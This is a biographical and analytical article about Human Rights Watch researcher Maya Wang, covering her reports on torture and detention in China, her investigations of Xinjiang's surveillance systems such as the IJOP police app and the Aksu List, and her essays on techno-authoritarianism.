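# Maya Wang: career at Human Rights Watch and work on surveillance in China

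## Education, entry into human rights work and first reports, to 2016

Maya Wang (王松蓮) is a human rights researcher who works mainly on China. She is deputy director of the Asia division, which includes the China staff, at Human Rights Watch, a New York-based non-profit that investigates and reports on rights abuses worldwide. She is best known for research on the Chinese state's use of technology for mass surveillance, but she worked on other subjects for several years first. Her Human Rights Watch staff biography, *Maya Wang*, lists work on torture, arbitrary detention, human rights defenders, civil society, disability rights and women's rights. It also describes her as an expert on Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang, the northwestern Chinese region that is home to the Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslim peoples.

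Human Rights Watch has about 450 staff of more than 70 nationalities, many of them lawyers, journalists or specialists in one country, according to *Human Rights Watch*, a profile it supplied to the photography site Visura. Its researchers find and interview people with direct knowledge of an abuse, check their accounts against other witnesses and any records, and read the relevant laws and official statistics. The organisation's lawyers and other colleagues review the draft, sometimes with outside experts. The published report ends with recommendations to particular ministries, courts or foreign governments. Staff then promote these recommendations by briefing journalists and pressing governments and UN bodies to act, which the organisation calls advocacy.

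Much human rights research is hard to do in China because the government does not let independent organisations carry it out, and people who talk to a foreign group risk punishment. Human Rights Watch therefore gave its Chinese interviewees pseudonyms. It did not pay them, so that nobody had a financial reason to talk.

Wang's published biographies, from ChinaFile's in 2017 to the one with NüVoices' podcast interview *A Conversation with Maya Wang* (2025), do not give her education, any earlier job or the year she joined Human Rights Watch. She was there by July 2013, when The Guardian's *China's disabled pupils face exclusion amid pressure to adapt, warns HRW* (2013) quoted her as a researcher in the Asia division. Yaqiu Wang, who has a master's degree from George Washington University and worked earlier at the Committee to Protect Journalists (Breakthrough Institute, *Yaqiu Wang*), is a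 different China researcher at the organisation.

Human Rights Watch published three long reports in these years on subjects that Wang's biography lists, but none names its author. The acknowledgements in the 2013 report on schooling for children with disabilities cover editors, reviewers and assistants. The 2015 report on police torture credits the "China team", and the 2016 report on the Communist Party's own detention system credits "a Human Rights Watch researcher". Wang spoke to the press about the first two reports, so she probably worked on both, but how much of the research or writing she did is unknown. Only the subject connects her to the third.

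### Schooling for children with disabilities

Chinese policy promises every child nine years of free schooling. In 2008 China ratified the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a UN treaty that commits governments to "inclusive" education, meaning that ordinary schools adjust so that children with disabilities can learn alongside everyone else. Human Rights Watch's *As Long as They Let Us Stay in Class* (2013) compares those promises with families' experiences of seeking schooling. It is based on 62 interviews in 12 provinces between December 2012 and May 2013, including 47 with children and young people with disabilities or their parents. Of these 47 young people, 18 attended mainstream schools, 17 attended special schools and 12 were out of school, six of whom had never attended school.

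Some mainstream schools refused to enrol such children. Others talked the parents into withdrawing them, or required a parent to sit in school every day. When one mother in Henan province tried to enrol her seven-year-old son, who had an attention disorder and an intellectual disability, the principal told her he would "affect other children". It took her two years and a large bribe to place him in a special school in another district.

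Children with disabilities who got into ordinary schools often could not follow the lessons. Pupils with hearing impairments lost track when the teacher walked around while talking and gave out no written notes. Parents had to carry children up and down stairs to classrooms and toilets. Teachers had classes of 30 to 60, little training and no support staff, and helping a pupil with a disability did not improve their performance ratings. People familiar with the official scheme, "study along with the class", jokingly called it "muddle along with the class". Human Rights Watch traced part of the problem to the wording of the regulations then in force, which required the child to be able to adapt to an ordinary class, whereas the treaty requires the school to make "reasonable accommodation" for the child.

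Students who finished secondary school had to take a medical examination. Universities received the results directly, and government guidelines allowed them to reject applicants with certain physical or mental conditions. Vocational colleges steered blind students into massage. One graduate who worked as a masseur estimated that 80 percent of blind people disliked the work, as he did, because they had been given no choice.

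The report's most quoted figure, from the quasi-governmental China Disabled Persons' Federation, is that 28 percent of children with disabilities were missing out on basic education. That figure is less certain than the press coverage suggested. In a footnote, Human Rights Watch recalculated the share from other official counts (126,000 children out of school, against 623,900 in special or mainstream schools) and got 17 percent. Both figures imply enrolment well below the near-universal rate that China reported for other children. Official sources also conflicted on whether most pupils with disabilities were in mainstream or special schools.

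Human Rights Watch called its findings nationally representative because the interviews came from 12 provinces and the laws it analysed were national. That claim holds for the rules but is less safe for the families, since disability advocates helped to arrange the interviews and would know more of the parents who had run into trouble. The report also includes evidence that does not depend on the interviews. In 2013 a disability activist asked all 31 provincial-level education bureaus what they had done about schools that denied admission to children with disabilities. The five that answered the question directly all wrote that they had never acted because they had never found a case or received a complaint. One of them was the bureau in Gansu province, where Human Rights Watch had itself documented a refusal.

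Wang told The Guardian that the government had "done quite a few things" for people with disabilities but had not gone far enough or put its resources in the right places. She also said that parents often did not know their children had equal rights, and that teachers in mainstream schools had little training or support.

### Police torture

In 2010 a villager named Zhao Zuohai left prison after 11 years because the neighbour he had supposedly murdered had come home alive. Zhao said police had tortured him into confessing. His case and others like it caused a public outcry, and the authorities introduced new safeguards. The most important was an "exclusionary rule", which forbids courts to use confessions that police obtained through torture; the legislature wrote it into the Criminal Procedure Law in 2012. Police also began to film some interrogations. The Ministry of Public Security, which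 runs the police, later announced that coerced confessions had fallen by 87 percent.

Human Rights Watch's *Tiger Chairs and Cell Bosses* (2015) examines whether the safeguards worked. Researchers interviewed 48 people, 18 of them former detainees and most of the others relatives and lawyers. They also used court verdicts, which the Supreme People's Court had required courts to post online since January 2014. They searched the roughly 158,000 criminal verdicts available for the first four months of that year for phrases such as "torture to extract confession", and found 432 in which suspects alleged torture. Judges threw out evidence in 23 of those cases and acquitted nobody.

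The absence of acquittals means less than it seems to. Chinese courts acquitted 825 of about 1.16 million defendants in 2013, or 0.07 percent, so a random batch of 432 verdicts would most likely contain no acquittals either. What judges did with the allegations is better evidence:

| How the judge dealt with the torture claim | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| Mentioned it and took it no further | 32 |
| Relied on documents alone | 247 |
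| Relied on the existing case record | 118 |
| Mentioned live witnesses, all of them police officers | 35 |

By law, prosecutors must show that police obtained a confession legally, but the documents judges relied on usually came from the police or were under police control. No defence witness or medical expert testified about torture in any of the 432 cases.

Interviewees described how officers evaded the safeguards. Some took suspects out of the detention centre, tortured them elsewhere, then brought them back and filmed the confession. Others used methods that left no visible injury. Former detainees said they were hung by the wrists, went days without sleep, and spent long periods in a "tiger chair", a metal chair that immobilises the person in it. Police also used some detainees as "cell bosses" to manage cells, and some of these bosses beat other detainees. DW's *Prison torture in China*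 (2015) reproduced the testimony of a former police officer who told Human Rights Watch that his superiors knew about the torture and tolerated it.

The organisation put much of the blame on the system's design. The same ministry ran the investigations and the detention centres, lawyers could not attend interrogations, and police could hold a suspect for 37 days before prosecutors had to approve an arrest. The organisation therefore mainly recommended allowing lawyers into interrogations and transferring the detention centres to the Ministry of Justice.

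This evidence cannot settle whether the ministry's 87 percent was right, because the search covered four months and had no earlier period for comparison. Courts could also withhold verdicts, and many allegations never appear in one. In its press release, Human Rights Watch (2015) accepted that the reforms seemed to have reduced some abuses inside detention centres. The research does not establish a national rate, but it provides good evidence that torture continued after the reforms and that courts rarely looked into it.

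The report also left out political suspects and did not focus on Tibet or Xinjiang, where researchers could hardly reach criminal suspects without endangering them. Wang, by then described as a China researcher, stressed this omission in a Reuters interview carried by Daily Sabah (2015), saying that "the torture of political criminal suspects is often worse". Four government departments did not answer Human Rights Watch's letters, and the foreign and public security ministries did not respond to press requests for comment, as IBTimes UK's *Police torture in China still routine despite reforms* noted. The next chance to press the government was the UN Committee against Torture's review of China's record, due in November 2015. In August Wang published "China Must be Pressed to End Torture by Police".

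### Signed articles

Articles like that one are the surest evidence of Wang's own writing in this period because they carry her name. Many belong to a series called Dispatches, in which Human Rights Watch staff comment on current events. One of the earliest in the organisation's list of her work for 2014 and 2015 is a piece of 2 October 2014 on what would come next for Hong Kong. In April 2015 she published at least four articles within eight days. On 13 April she wrote about China's "chilling message to women" and, in another article, argued that a new law on foreign non-governmental organisations would help to silence critics. She wrote about the silencing of a veteran journalist on 15 April and a key domestic violence case on 20 April.

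Over the next sixteen months, Human Rights Watch published her work on an activist's death in custody, on FIFA and Hong Kong, and on how the government's crackdown punished its targets' families. None of these titles is about surveillance technology.

### The Party's own detention system

The Communist Party also detained people itself, separately from the police and courts. Under a practice called *shuanggui*, or "double designation", it could order any of its 88 million members to appear at a designated place at a designated time. Officers of its discipline commissions then held members, often in a hostel or Party training centre, and typically questioned them until they confessed. The practice dated from 1990 and had no basis in Chinese law. President Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign, which began in late 2012, relied heavily on it.

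Human Rights Watch's *Special Measures* (2016) uses much the same method as the police torture report, with fewer witnesses. Most of the dozens of former detainees, relatives and lawyers whom researchers approached declined or did not reply. Twenty-one people agreed to talk, only four of them former *shuanggui* detainees. To supplement the interviews, researchers drew 35 detailed cases from more than 200 Chinese press reports and searched the verdict database again, which by then held about 2.2 million verdicts. They found 38 cases in which a defendant claimed to have been tortured in Party detention.

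The former detainees described beatings, sleep deprivation and orders to stand or sit for hours or days. The report also describes how prosecutors used the confessions. Evidence from *shuanggui* was not admissible in court, so prosecutors needed suspects to confess again in a legal setting. Some prosecutors joined the Party's interrogations, then asked the detainee to repeat the same statement as part of a criminal case. Several detainees who tried to retract their statements were told that doing so would send them back to *shuanggui*. When defence lawyers raised the torture at trial, judges replied that internal Party investigations lay outside the court's authority. The exclusionary rule of 2012 was therefore almost useless to these defendants, although nothing in its wording exempted the Party.

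All the defendants in the 38 verdicts were convicted, and Human Rights Watch found no judge who had excluded evidence because of torture in *shuanggui*. Recording the interrogations gave detainees little protection. At the trial over the death of a detainee named Yu Qiyi, a discipline officer agreed that the camera had been covered with newspaper in the room where interrogators held Yu's head in water. Quartz's *A Human Rights Watch report details first-hand accounts of torture* cites press reports of 11 deaths in *shuanggui* between 2010 and 2015.

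Every former detainee and relative who spoke to the researchers said that the corruption charges were false, but they had reasons to say so, which weakens the evidence. Human Rights Watch took no position on the detainees' guilt, and checked the accounts against court records or official media reports. The verdicts independently support one point, since in them judges state that courts would not look at what the Party had done. The research also covers little of how the most senior officials were treated, because all but one of the sources dealt with local commissions rather than the central one in Beijing.

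Quartz called the report the first to contain first-hand interviews with detainees. It was at most the first by a rights group, because two former officials from Hunan had already told the Associated Press about their torture after their release in 2014. The authorities rearrested both men, and courts sentenced them to 13 and 20 years in prison, which helps explain why so few others would talk.

Sophie Richardson, then the organisation's China director, presented the findings at the Foreign Correspondents' Club in Hong Kong on 6 December 2016 and called for *shuanggui* to be abolished immediately, according to FCC Hong Kong's *Revealed*. Human Rights Watch had sent questions to the Party's central discipline commission and three government departments that August, but none had replied by the time the report came out.

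## How surveillance became her main subject, 2016 to 2020

Two weeks before Sophie Richardson presented the *shuanggui* findings in Hong Kong, Human Rights Watch reported that police in Xinjiang were collecting residents' passports. That work led to research on biometrics (bodily data that identify a person, such as DNA, fingerprints and voice samples), then on police databases, and from 2018 on the software that helped officials choose whom to detain. The news releases of 2016 and 2017 quote Richardson and name no author, so they do not show what part Wang played. In February 2018 the organisation quoted Wang instead, as senior China researcher, and its main report on the software, published in May 2019, credits her with the research and writing.

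### Passports, DNA and voices

In October 2016 police in the city of Shihezi told residents to hand in their passports for an "annual review", after which the police would keep them. Radio Free Asia's *China Recalls Passports Across Xinjiang Amid Ongoing Security Crackdown* (2016) reported the order within a day. Human Rights Watch (2016) then telephoned immigration offices to find out how widely it applied. When a caller asked for the official text, one officer replied, "Documentation is not for you to read." Seven offices elsewhere in Xinjiang confirmed the order, and officers said it came from the regional police. But several officials in Urumqi, the regional capital, had received no such instruction, and an office in Tacheng that had confirmed the recall later said it had not yet begun.

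The state-run Global Times confirmed the policy three days after the research came out, as Agence France-Presse reported on NDTV (2016). Anonymous officials told the paper that the policy responded to a rising threat of terrorism and would not disrupt ordinary people's travel plans, according to a summary by CCAS, an Indian research centre. Chinese law lets the authorities take a passport only from someone involved in a case, so a recall across a whole region had no obvious legal basis. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that the authorities were returning some Uyghurs' passports but still tightly controlling those who travelled.

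The same phone calls confirmed that anyone in Xinjiang who applied for a passport had to give the police a DNA sample, a voice sample, fingerprints and a three-dimensional image of themselves. The researchers followed this up, and in May 2017 Human Rights Watch published a study of DNA collection across China, based on police notices, calls for tender and people's posts on social media. By late 2015 the national police database held DNA data on more than 40 million people. Police said they used it to solve crimes and identify bodies, but they also sampled people they did not suspect of anything. In 2013 they took DNA from more than 5,000 male students at one college in Shandong province. The college told journalists that the police wanted a database of migrants, but the police said they were investigating thefts on campus.

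In September 2016, the Xinjiang police invited bids worth 80 million yuan (about $11.6 million) for 12 DNA sequencers and related equipment. Four DNA experts told the researchers that this was enough to profile a large number of people, although the full tender was not public. The police confirmed that they were buying at least $8.7 million of equipment, according to CCAS's summary of a South China Morning Post report. Yves Moreau, a computational biologist, estimated that the equipment could process up to 10,000 samples a day. Nature separately reported, in an article in Scientific American, that Xinjiang officials had bought a more advanced sequencer, which could be used to determine ancestry and eye colour.

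By December 2017 Human Rights Watch could describe a much larger programme, in which the authorities were collecting DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from all Xinjiang residents aged 12 to 65, partly through a free health scheme called "Physicals for All". The evidence came from the government, whose officials in Aksu had posted the region-wide plan online that July with an instruction to send blood types to the county police, according to The Himalayan Times' *Rights group criticizes China for mass DNA collection in Xinjiang*.

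Human Rights Watch (2017) found that police in Anhui province had gathered 70,000 voice samples by 2015 and were testing a system from the Chinese company iFlytek that could pick out a target's voice in live phone calls. It used automatic speaker recognition, a form of artificial intelligence that matches a voice to stored samples. Chinese media credited the system with stopping a telephone scam while the victim was still on the line. A speech recognition expert told the researchers that such a system could search at most 50 phone lines at once for one voice, and that emotion in a speaker's voice could make it less accurate. iFlytek did not answer a letter from Human Rights Watch.

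In November 2017 Human Rights Watch described the "Police Cloud", a set of provincial systems that pool citizens' data to track and predict the activities of activists, dissidents and ethnic minorities, among others. The Ministry of Public Security had issued a regulation on this kind of data sharing in 2015, according to Nextgov's *What Do China's Police Collect on Citizens in Order to Predict Crime?* (2017). A surveillance specialist working with the ministry had said in a presentation that warnings based on the pooled data let the public "taste the sweetness".

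### The camps

In September 2017 Human Rights Watch (2017) reported that the authorities in Xinjiang had held thousands of Turkic Muslims in political education camps since about April. Detainees reportedly had no trial and had to learn Chinese and renounce their ethnic and religious identities. Human Rights Watch had interviewed only three relatives of detainees, but Xinjiang's state media had also written about the camps, sometimes proudly. One article said that a facility in Hotan had "trained" more than 2,000 people, and described a medicine seller who was "initially very reluctant" but eventually told a crowd of 5,000 how extremism had harmed him. The state media coverage confirmed that the camps existed and roughly what happened in them, but not how many people they held.

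The testimony improved the following year, when Human Rights Watch interviewed 58 former Xinjiang residents, including five former detainees and 38 relatives of detainees. Beijing first denied that the camps existed, then said they were vocational training centres that people attended voluntarily. According to Euronews (2018), Beijing argued that the centres promoted economic growth and social mobility, and that militants and separatists seriously threatened the region. There had been deadly attacks, including the bombing of an Urumqi market in 2014, but that does not explain why relatives described detention without a warrant or any evidence of a crime.

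For the most part, the relatives could only guess why officials had taken one person and not another. They mentioned foreign travel, headscarves, or an arrest in the family. Much of the explanation came from three studies of a police computer system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP).

### Official documents, February 2018

Human Rights Watch's *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region* (2018) was the organisation's first study of the IJOP. Xinjiang police had been posting procurement notices for the system since August 2016. The supplier belonged to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor that had announced a contract to predict terrorism from citizens' everyday behaviour. Nobody had yet examined any of the software, and the researchers compared the notices with local officials' work reports and accounts from people who had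 seen the system in use.

The notices describe a system that took in data from security cameras, checkpoints and "wifi sniffers", devices that record the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also drew on existing records of people's health, banking, vehicles and family planning. Officials collected more data by visiting homes, in some cases every day. A businessman in Urumqi gave the researchers a form he had to fill in for the IJOP in 2017, with questions about how often he prayed, which mosque he attended and whether he had visited any of 26 "sensitive" countries.

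The system sent officials lists of people to investigate, and they were supposed to act the same day. Two interviewees said they had seen it generate lists of people for police to round up. One work report mentions villagers whose phones had been cut off over unpaid bills. A police researcher on a similar project in Kashgar prefecture gave the example of someone who usually bought 5 kilos of fertiliser and suddenly bought 15. Officers would visit, check how the person was using the fertiliser, and lower the alert if they found no problem.

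Xinjiang police publicised two cases in which the IJOP had helped them with ordinary crime, one involving a petty thief. Wang called the system a "black box" whose workings most residents knew nothing about. The researchers also knew little about how it worked. They had good evidence that its lists led to detentions, but only scattered examples of what put a person on a list, and they could not tell whether the system was connected to the Police Cloud or the biometric databases.

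### The police app, May 2019

The next evidence was a phone app that officials used to communicate with the IJOP. The app was publicly available in early 2018, when the researchers were looking for information about the system. "So we downloaded it," Wang said in *China's 'Big Brother' App* (2019), a Human Rights Watch interview about the research. The organisation's information security director, Seamus Tuohy, extracted the Chinese phrases from the code and sent them to her. She could make out "religious atmosphere", "package delivery" and "arrest", but could not tell how they fitted together.

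Human Rights Watch decided to reverse engineer the app, which meant taking the finished program apart to learn what it did without its makers' documents. The organization had never done this before and brought in Cure53, a Berlin security company. Cure53 spent ten days on the app in late 2018, with money from the Open Technology Fund, which the US government finances. Neither Wang, who could not read the code, nor Cure53's staff, who could not read Chinese, could interpret the app alone. Some phrases also required local knowledge, including one that referred to people who had made the pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission.

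To avoid detection, the team never logged in or contacted the police servers. They checked that the app was genuine by comparing its digital signature with that of another app on a Chinese government website. The signatures matched, and both belonged to a company that CETC wholly owned at the time. Someone who knew the app also recognised the team's screenshots.

The resulting report, Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), describes how a typical alert worked. If a household's electricity use looked unusual, the system sent an official the dates and the meter reading. The official investigated and chose an explanation from a menu: new appliances, renovation, farming, suspicious tools, or no explanation. The official then decided whether the police should look further. Other alerts concerned people who had stayed abroad "too long", people whose relatives had recently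 got a new phone number, phones the system had lost track of, and drivers buying petrol for a car registered to someone else.

Officials also recorded people's height, blood type, car colour and political affiliation, and whether they used any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp. They could mark a person as one of 36 types needing special attention. Some of the criteria were religious, but most applied to anybody. The word "terrorism" seemed to appear on only one form, although officials had to check phones for violent material. Human Rights Watch concluded from this that countering real terrorism was not a central goal of the system.

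At checkpoints, the system could prompt officers to collect information from a person, hold them for questioning or arrest them immediately. Alim, a former detainee, said he moved around freely for a week after his release, until an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Police told him they updated the list every day and he had better stay at home.

Cure53 was more cautious than the published report. Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "IJOP"* (2018) grades 24 findings by how certain the company was that each pointed to a human rights violation:

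| Grade | Meaning | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven | Code and app screens clearly indicate a violation | 3 | Recording blood type and political views |
| Evident | Code strongly suggests a violation | 1 | Logging encrypted messaging apps |
| Assumed | Signs of a violation, but wider context unknown | 15 | Mapping nearby wifi networks |
| Unclear | Initial suspicion not confirmed | 5 | Scanning book titles |

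Cure53 counts four proved violations in its introduction, which is right only if the "Evident" finding is included. The "Proven" label is also debatable in places. One item with that label is a form for reporting tools that could be used to make explosives, and police in many countries might want such reports. Cure53 noted that police could say they were checking electricity use to find indoor cannabis growers. The company measured the app against the European Convention on Human Rights, which does not bind China, and left the final legal judgement to others. Its evidence of what the forms contained is stronger than its evidence that each form broke the law.

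Human Rights Watch at first wrongly stated that the app checked people's identity photos using facial recognition from Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. Megvii objected that nobody had ever actively used the Face++ account in the code. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the code, which was part of the log-in function, did not work, and published a correction. ABC News then corrected its own story, Ordonez and Jung's *China is using app to collect personal information on its citizens* (2019). The error concerned one supplier and did not affect the findings about what officials collected.

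Neither CETC nor the subsidiary that developed the app had answered the organisation's letter when the report came out. Chinese authorities maintained that their systems were sophisticated and targeted terrorists "with precision", and said in a March 2019 white paper that they had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Wang replied that Beijing had dismissed reports of abuse as misinterpretation, but that the app was "hard-coded" proof and difficult to refute. Her claim is fair for the instructions officials received, but the app contained no live data, so it could not show how many people the system had flagged or what had happened to them.

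### Fixed rules or machine learning

News coverage often presented the IJOP as artificial intelligence that predicted crime. A program can flag people automatically without machine learning. A rule-based system follows rules that people wrote in advance, such as sending an officer if the driver is not the car's registered owner. In machine learning, software finds patterns in past examples, and even its developers may not be able to explain why it flagged a particular person.

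The evidence suggests that the system used fixed rules to decide who was suspicious. Human Rights Watch found that much of it seemed to work through simple "if a, then b" conditions and might be less sophisticated than the authorities advertised. The fertiliser example from 2018 also requires only a comparison with past purchases. Some of the cameras that fed the system used facial recognition, which relies on machine learning, but identifying a passer-by is a different task from deciding whether that person is suspicious. Human Rights Watch could not examine the central computers, which may have done more advanced analysis. In 2017, CETC and the Xinjiang police set up a laboratory that funded research on predicting behaviour.

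Wang herself described the system as intrusive but "crude and labor-intensive". It needed huge numbers of police and officials to answer its alerts.

### The Aksu List, December 2020

The app revealed the criteria but did not identify the people detained. In August 2020 Radio Free Asia gave Human Rights Watch a leaked spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture, which an anonymous source had supplied in late 2018. The spreadsheet, "List of IJOP Trainees", named more than 2,000 detainees and gave a short reason for each detention.

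Human Rights Watch (2020) checked the list itself, with help from two outside experts on Xinjiang. Uyghurs abroad identified 18 people on the list as close relatives. Of 27 Chinese mobile numbers, 14 led to accounts on the messaging service WeChat, most of which seemed to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. But only two of nearly 200 identity numbers matched a public court blacklist, and a search for the verdicts of 20 people with listed convictions found none. The same source had also provided recordings whose embedded coordinates pointed to a known camp. These checks make a forgery unlikely, though they cannot confirm each entry.

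"Ms. T", a detainee on the list, received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and the list records their length to the second. The IJOP flagged her for "links to sensitive countries". Police interrogated her around the date of detention on the list and asked about her sister, who lived abroad. When the researchers rang the foreign number, the sister answered. She had had no direct contact with her family since the interrogation, but had heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was working in a factory and could go home only at weekends. She believed the work was forced. Nobody outside the system knows which official approved the detention, or what else that official considered.

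Many other entries also concern lawful behaviour, sometimes from long ago. Officials detained one man for studying the Quran in the mid-1980s and letting his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. They detained a woman over two trips within Xinjiang in 2013, and others for repeatedly switching off their phones or for being young and "untrustworthy". About a tenth of the entries mention terrorism or extremism, but none of these includes an allegation that the person committed or planned violence. Roughly four in five of the people in those entries were listed because of a relative.

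The list included only detainees, so it cannot show how many people the IJOP flagged but officials then left alone. The written reasons may also not always be the real ones. An official who had worked with the system told the researchers in mid-2019 that each area had quotas for arrests, so officers had picked up drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours, and accused them of extremism. Later, officials exhausted by the number of alerts asked villagers leading questions ("You didn't go anywhere?") and filled in the form to say that all was well. This is one person's account, but it suggests that neither the software nor its rules fully determined who went to the camps.

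Wang called predictive policing a "pseudo-scientific fig leaf" for repression. Independent evidence of the wider campaign followed within weeks, when The Intercept (2021) published an investigation of a huge Urumqi police database it had obtained. The files came from software by a different company, Landasoft, and include police reports on surveillance and on people sent to re-education camps, but they do not verify the Aksu List.

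By then officials were using IJOP data not only for detention but also to screen applicants for police jobs and poverty relief. In Turpan they used it to choose politically reliable people for factory work in other parts of China. A procurement document from January 2020 indicates that CETC had also built an IJOP for Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region, for about $43 million. Ningxia has China's highest concentration of Hui Muslims. Human Rights Watch could not establish how the authorities there were using it, and CETC did not respond to its questions.

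## Senior posts and public arguments, 2021 to 2026

Wang was a senior China researcher when Human Rights Watch published its findings on the Aksu List in December 2020. Just over five years later she was deputy director for Asia. Her title changed several times in between, and her staff biography did not always match the press releases. In May 2024 the biography listed her as "associate director in the Asia division", but a release the following month still listed her as acting China director. The dates below therefore come mainly from press releases and bylines, though the date for associate Asia director comes from NüVoices.

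| Title | Dated uses |
|---|---|
| Senior China researcher | October 2017 to February 2021 |
| Acting China director | May 2023 to June 2024 |
| Associate China director | April 2025 (in her biography by December 2024) |
| Associate Asia director | November 2025 |
| Deputy Asia director | From February 2026 |

Some descriptions of Wang call her "China director". None of these Human Rights Watch releases does so without adding "acting" or "associate".

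Sophie Richardson was China director from 2006 to 2023, according to Chinese Human Rights Defenders (2025), a coalition of rights groups that she joined as co-executive director in January 2025. The month she left is unclear. Human Rights Watch called Wang acting director on 4 May 2023, but The Washington Times still quoted Richardson as China director that July. Wang may have been standing in for her at first, or the newspaper may have used an old title.

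Richardson had overseen the organisation's research and advocacy on China, and an acting director would presumably do the same. Wang's biography does not describe the duties of any of her posts or list the countries besides China that she covers as deputy Asia director.

Wang testified to a Canadian parliamentary committee on 6 May 2024 (openparliament.ca, 2024). She said she had tracked abuses in China for 17 years, which puts the start of this work in about 2007, six years before she first appears in the press as a Human Rights Watch researcher. She asked Canada to ban imports from Xinjiang, as a US law on Uyghur forced labour does, and to make companies deal with abuses in their supply chains. She also called for sanctions on Chinese and Hong Kong officials, because Hong Kong had adopted a second national security law that March.

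Outside Human Rights Watch, Wang sits on the board of the Hong Kong Democracy Council, a non-profit in Washington. She is also a distinguished fellow and faculty associate at Arizona State University's Leadership, Diplomacy, and National Security Lab. Her Human Rights Watch biography listed the fellowship in December 2024 but not in May. A 2021 list of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics included her.

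### The "technosphere"

On 8 April 2021 *Foreign Affairs* published Wang's essay *China's Techno-Authoritarianism Has Gone Global*, which Human Rights Watch (2021) also put on its website. The essay is about China's "technosphere", her term for the networks, apps, navigation and logistics systems that Chinese companies and agencies build and increasingly export. She argued that the Chinese state's values come with these products. She called the resulting form of rule "techno-authoritarianism", a term that covers efficiency as well as social control.

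Part of the efficiency Wang described was that Beijing could now watch its own officials, whom it had long struggled to control from a distance. In 2019 the government required them to download an app on which they had to study Xi Jinping's ideas and answer quizzes. Officials working on Xi's anti-poverty campaign had to record poor people's incomes, disabilities and bank account numbers, while the government collected the officials' GPS locations to check that they were doing the work. Wang thought Beijing hoped to meet people's material needs and create a loyal bureaucracy without elections, a free press or independent courts.

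She argued that this model was gaining ground abroad because the technology was cheap and worked well. Governments bought it expecting control and efficiency, and China gained influence and data. Even private Chinese companies were vulnerable to state pressure, and outsiders could not easily find out what they did.

That is a good reason to be careful about giving these companies data. But the essay has little evidence that countries that buy Chinese networks begin to govern more like China. One example is also shaky. Wang wrote, without explanation, that China's satellite navigation system "prevails" over the American GPS in more than 160 countries, and she called the system Baidu, which is a search company. In a later essay, she correctly called it Beidou.

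Wang also criticised the United States at length. The Trump administration had set up the Clean Network programme to keep Chinese apps, carriers and cloud services away from American users' data. She wrote that much of the world saw the rivalry with China, which Washington portrayed as good against evil, as "little more than evil versus evil". The US government had carried out mass surveillance too, and big American technology companies made money by exploiting people's data. The United States and its four partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance had pressed companies to give governments access to encrypted messages.

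She therefore wanted Washington to reform its own surveillance laws first, regulate how companies collect and share personal data, and consider banning police use of facial recognition. She also suggested using the Global Magnitsky Act, a US law that allows sanctions on foreign rights abusers, against companies that contribute to China's mass surveillance. She dismissed international AI principles such as "fairness" as hazy and asked for legally binding rules.

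She returned to the subject in October 2022 with *Where Are the Techno-Democracies?*, an essay on the Human Rights Watch (2022) website that explains more of the technology. Artificial intelligence converts camera footage into descriptions that police can search as text. These can include the direction of a crowd, the colour of an object or whether somebody has arched eyebrows, so an officer can search for a red umbrella, even in real time. Wang warned against overestimating these capabilities, since Chinese police often had trouble combining data from different departments.

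In most of the 2022 essay, Wang argues against the idea that technology from democracies is automatically safe. TikTok did threaten privacy, she wrote, but anyone could buy sensitive data on almost every American from commercial brokers, because Congress had never passed a general privacy law. North American companies had reportedly helped to build China's internet censorship system, and the Clean Network's list of trusted firms included some US companies that supplied China's surveillance industry. She called for the repeal of Section 702, a provision of US surveillance law, to end bulk data collection. She also wanted research into whether American restrictions on Chinese technology companies were working.

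The two essays are not fully consistent. The first presents Chinese technology as carrying authoritarian values with it. In the second, Wang called it simplistic to think that building democratic values into technology could replace proper oversight. The arguments are compatible if what matters most is the law that governs a company and the state's power over it. Wang later moved closer to saying this, telling NüVoices in November 2025 that "the technology itself, the hardware itself, is not as important," and pointed instead to the political and legal system behind it.

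The *Foreign Affairs* essay seems to have drawn no direct published rebuttal. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, came closest to an opposing view in *China's Tech-Enhanced Authoritarianism*, although she was not replying to Wang. She called China's system a direct and major threat and argued that democracies must be clear about why their alternative is better. Someone who agrees with Hoffman could object that "evil versus evil" equates a government that courts and voters can restrain with one they cannot. But Wang was describing how the contest looked to other countries, and in 2022 she wrote that China's surveillance of its own citizens might be unprecedented and faced few meaningful checks. Their disagreement is about whether other countries will believe the American case before the United States changes its own practices.

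New America, a think tank, has criticised the habit of treating the rivalry as a zero-sum contest between a Chinese and an American model, in which national security comes before domestic concerns. Wang called the rivalry a "battle over values", but she put domestic reform first.

### Prison sentences in Xinjiang

Human Rights Watch also continued its research on Xinjiang, with the studies of prison sentences, phone searches, mosques and village names described below. It quoted Wang on these studies but again did not name any researcher.

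Most international attention had gone to Xinjiang's camps, but the region's courts were also sending people to prison. In February 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that the courts had convicted and sentenced more than 250,000 people since late 2016. Official statistics recorded 99,326 people sentenced in 2017 and 133,198 in 2018. The share of sentences longer than five years rose from about 11 percent before 2017 to 87 percent in 2017.

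Human Rights Watch analysed nearly 60 cases to find out what people had done. It had verdicts for seven of them and relied on material such as indictments, leaked documents and official messages to families for the other 51. Jin Huaide, a Hui Muslim, received a seven-year sentence in 2015 for organising trips abroad to study the Quran and holding religious meetings. Prosecutors challenged the verdict in 2017 as too light, and a court sentenced him to life in prison for the same conduct. In another case, prosecutors charged four members of a Uyghur family with assisting terrorism because they had visited a relative, a university lecturer, in Turkey and given him $2,500, a gold ring and a musical instrument.

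This sample is too small, and too dependent on families and leaks, to show what share of the 250,000 convictions were baseless. The cases also vary. One man's offence was selling cigarettes without a licence, and an appeal court cleared another man of assisting terrorism and cut his sentence from 15 years to five. Only one of the seven verdicts was in the official online database, where Human Rights Watch had searched thousands of verdicts for its work on police torture. The official figures are better evidence that punishment became much harsher, though they do not show what the defendants had done.

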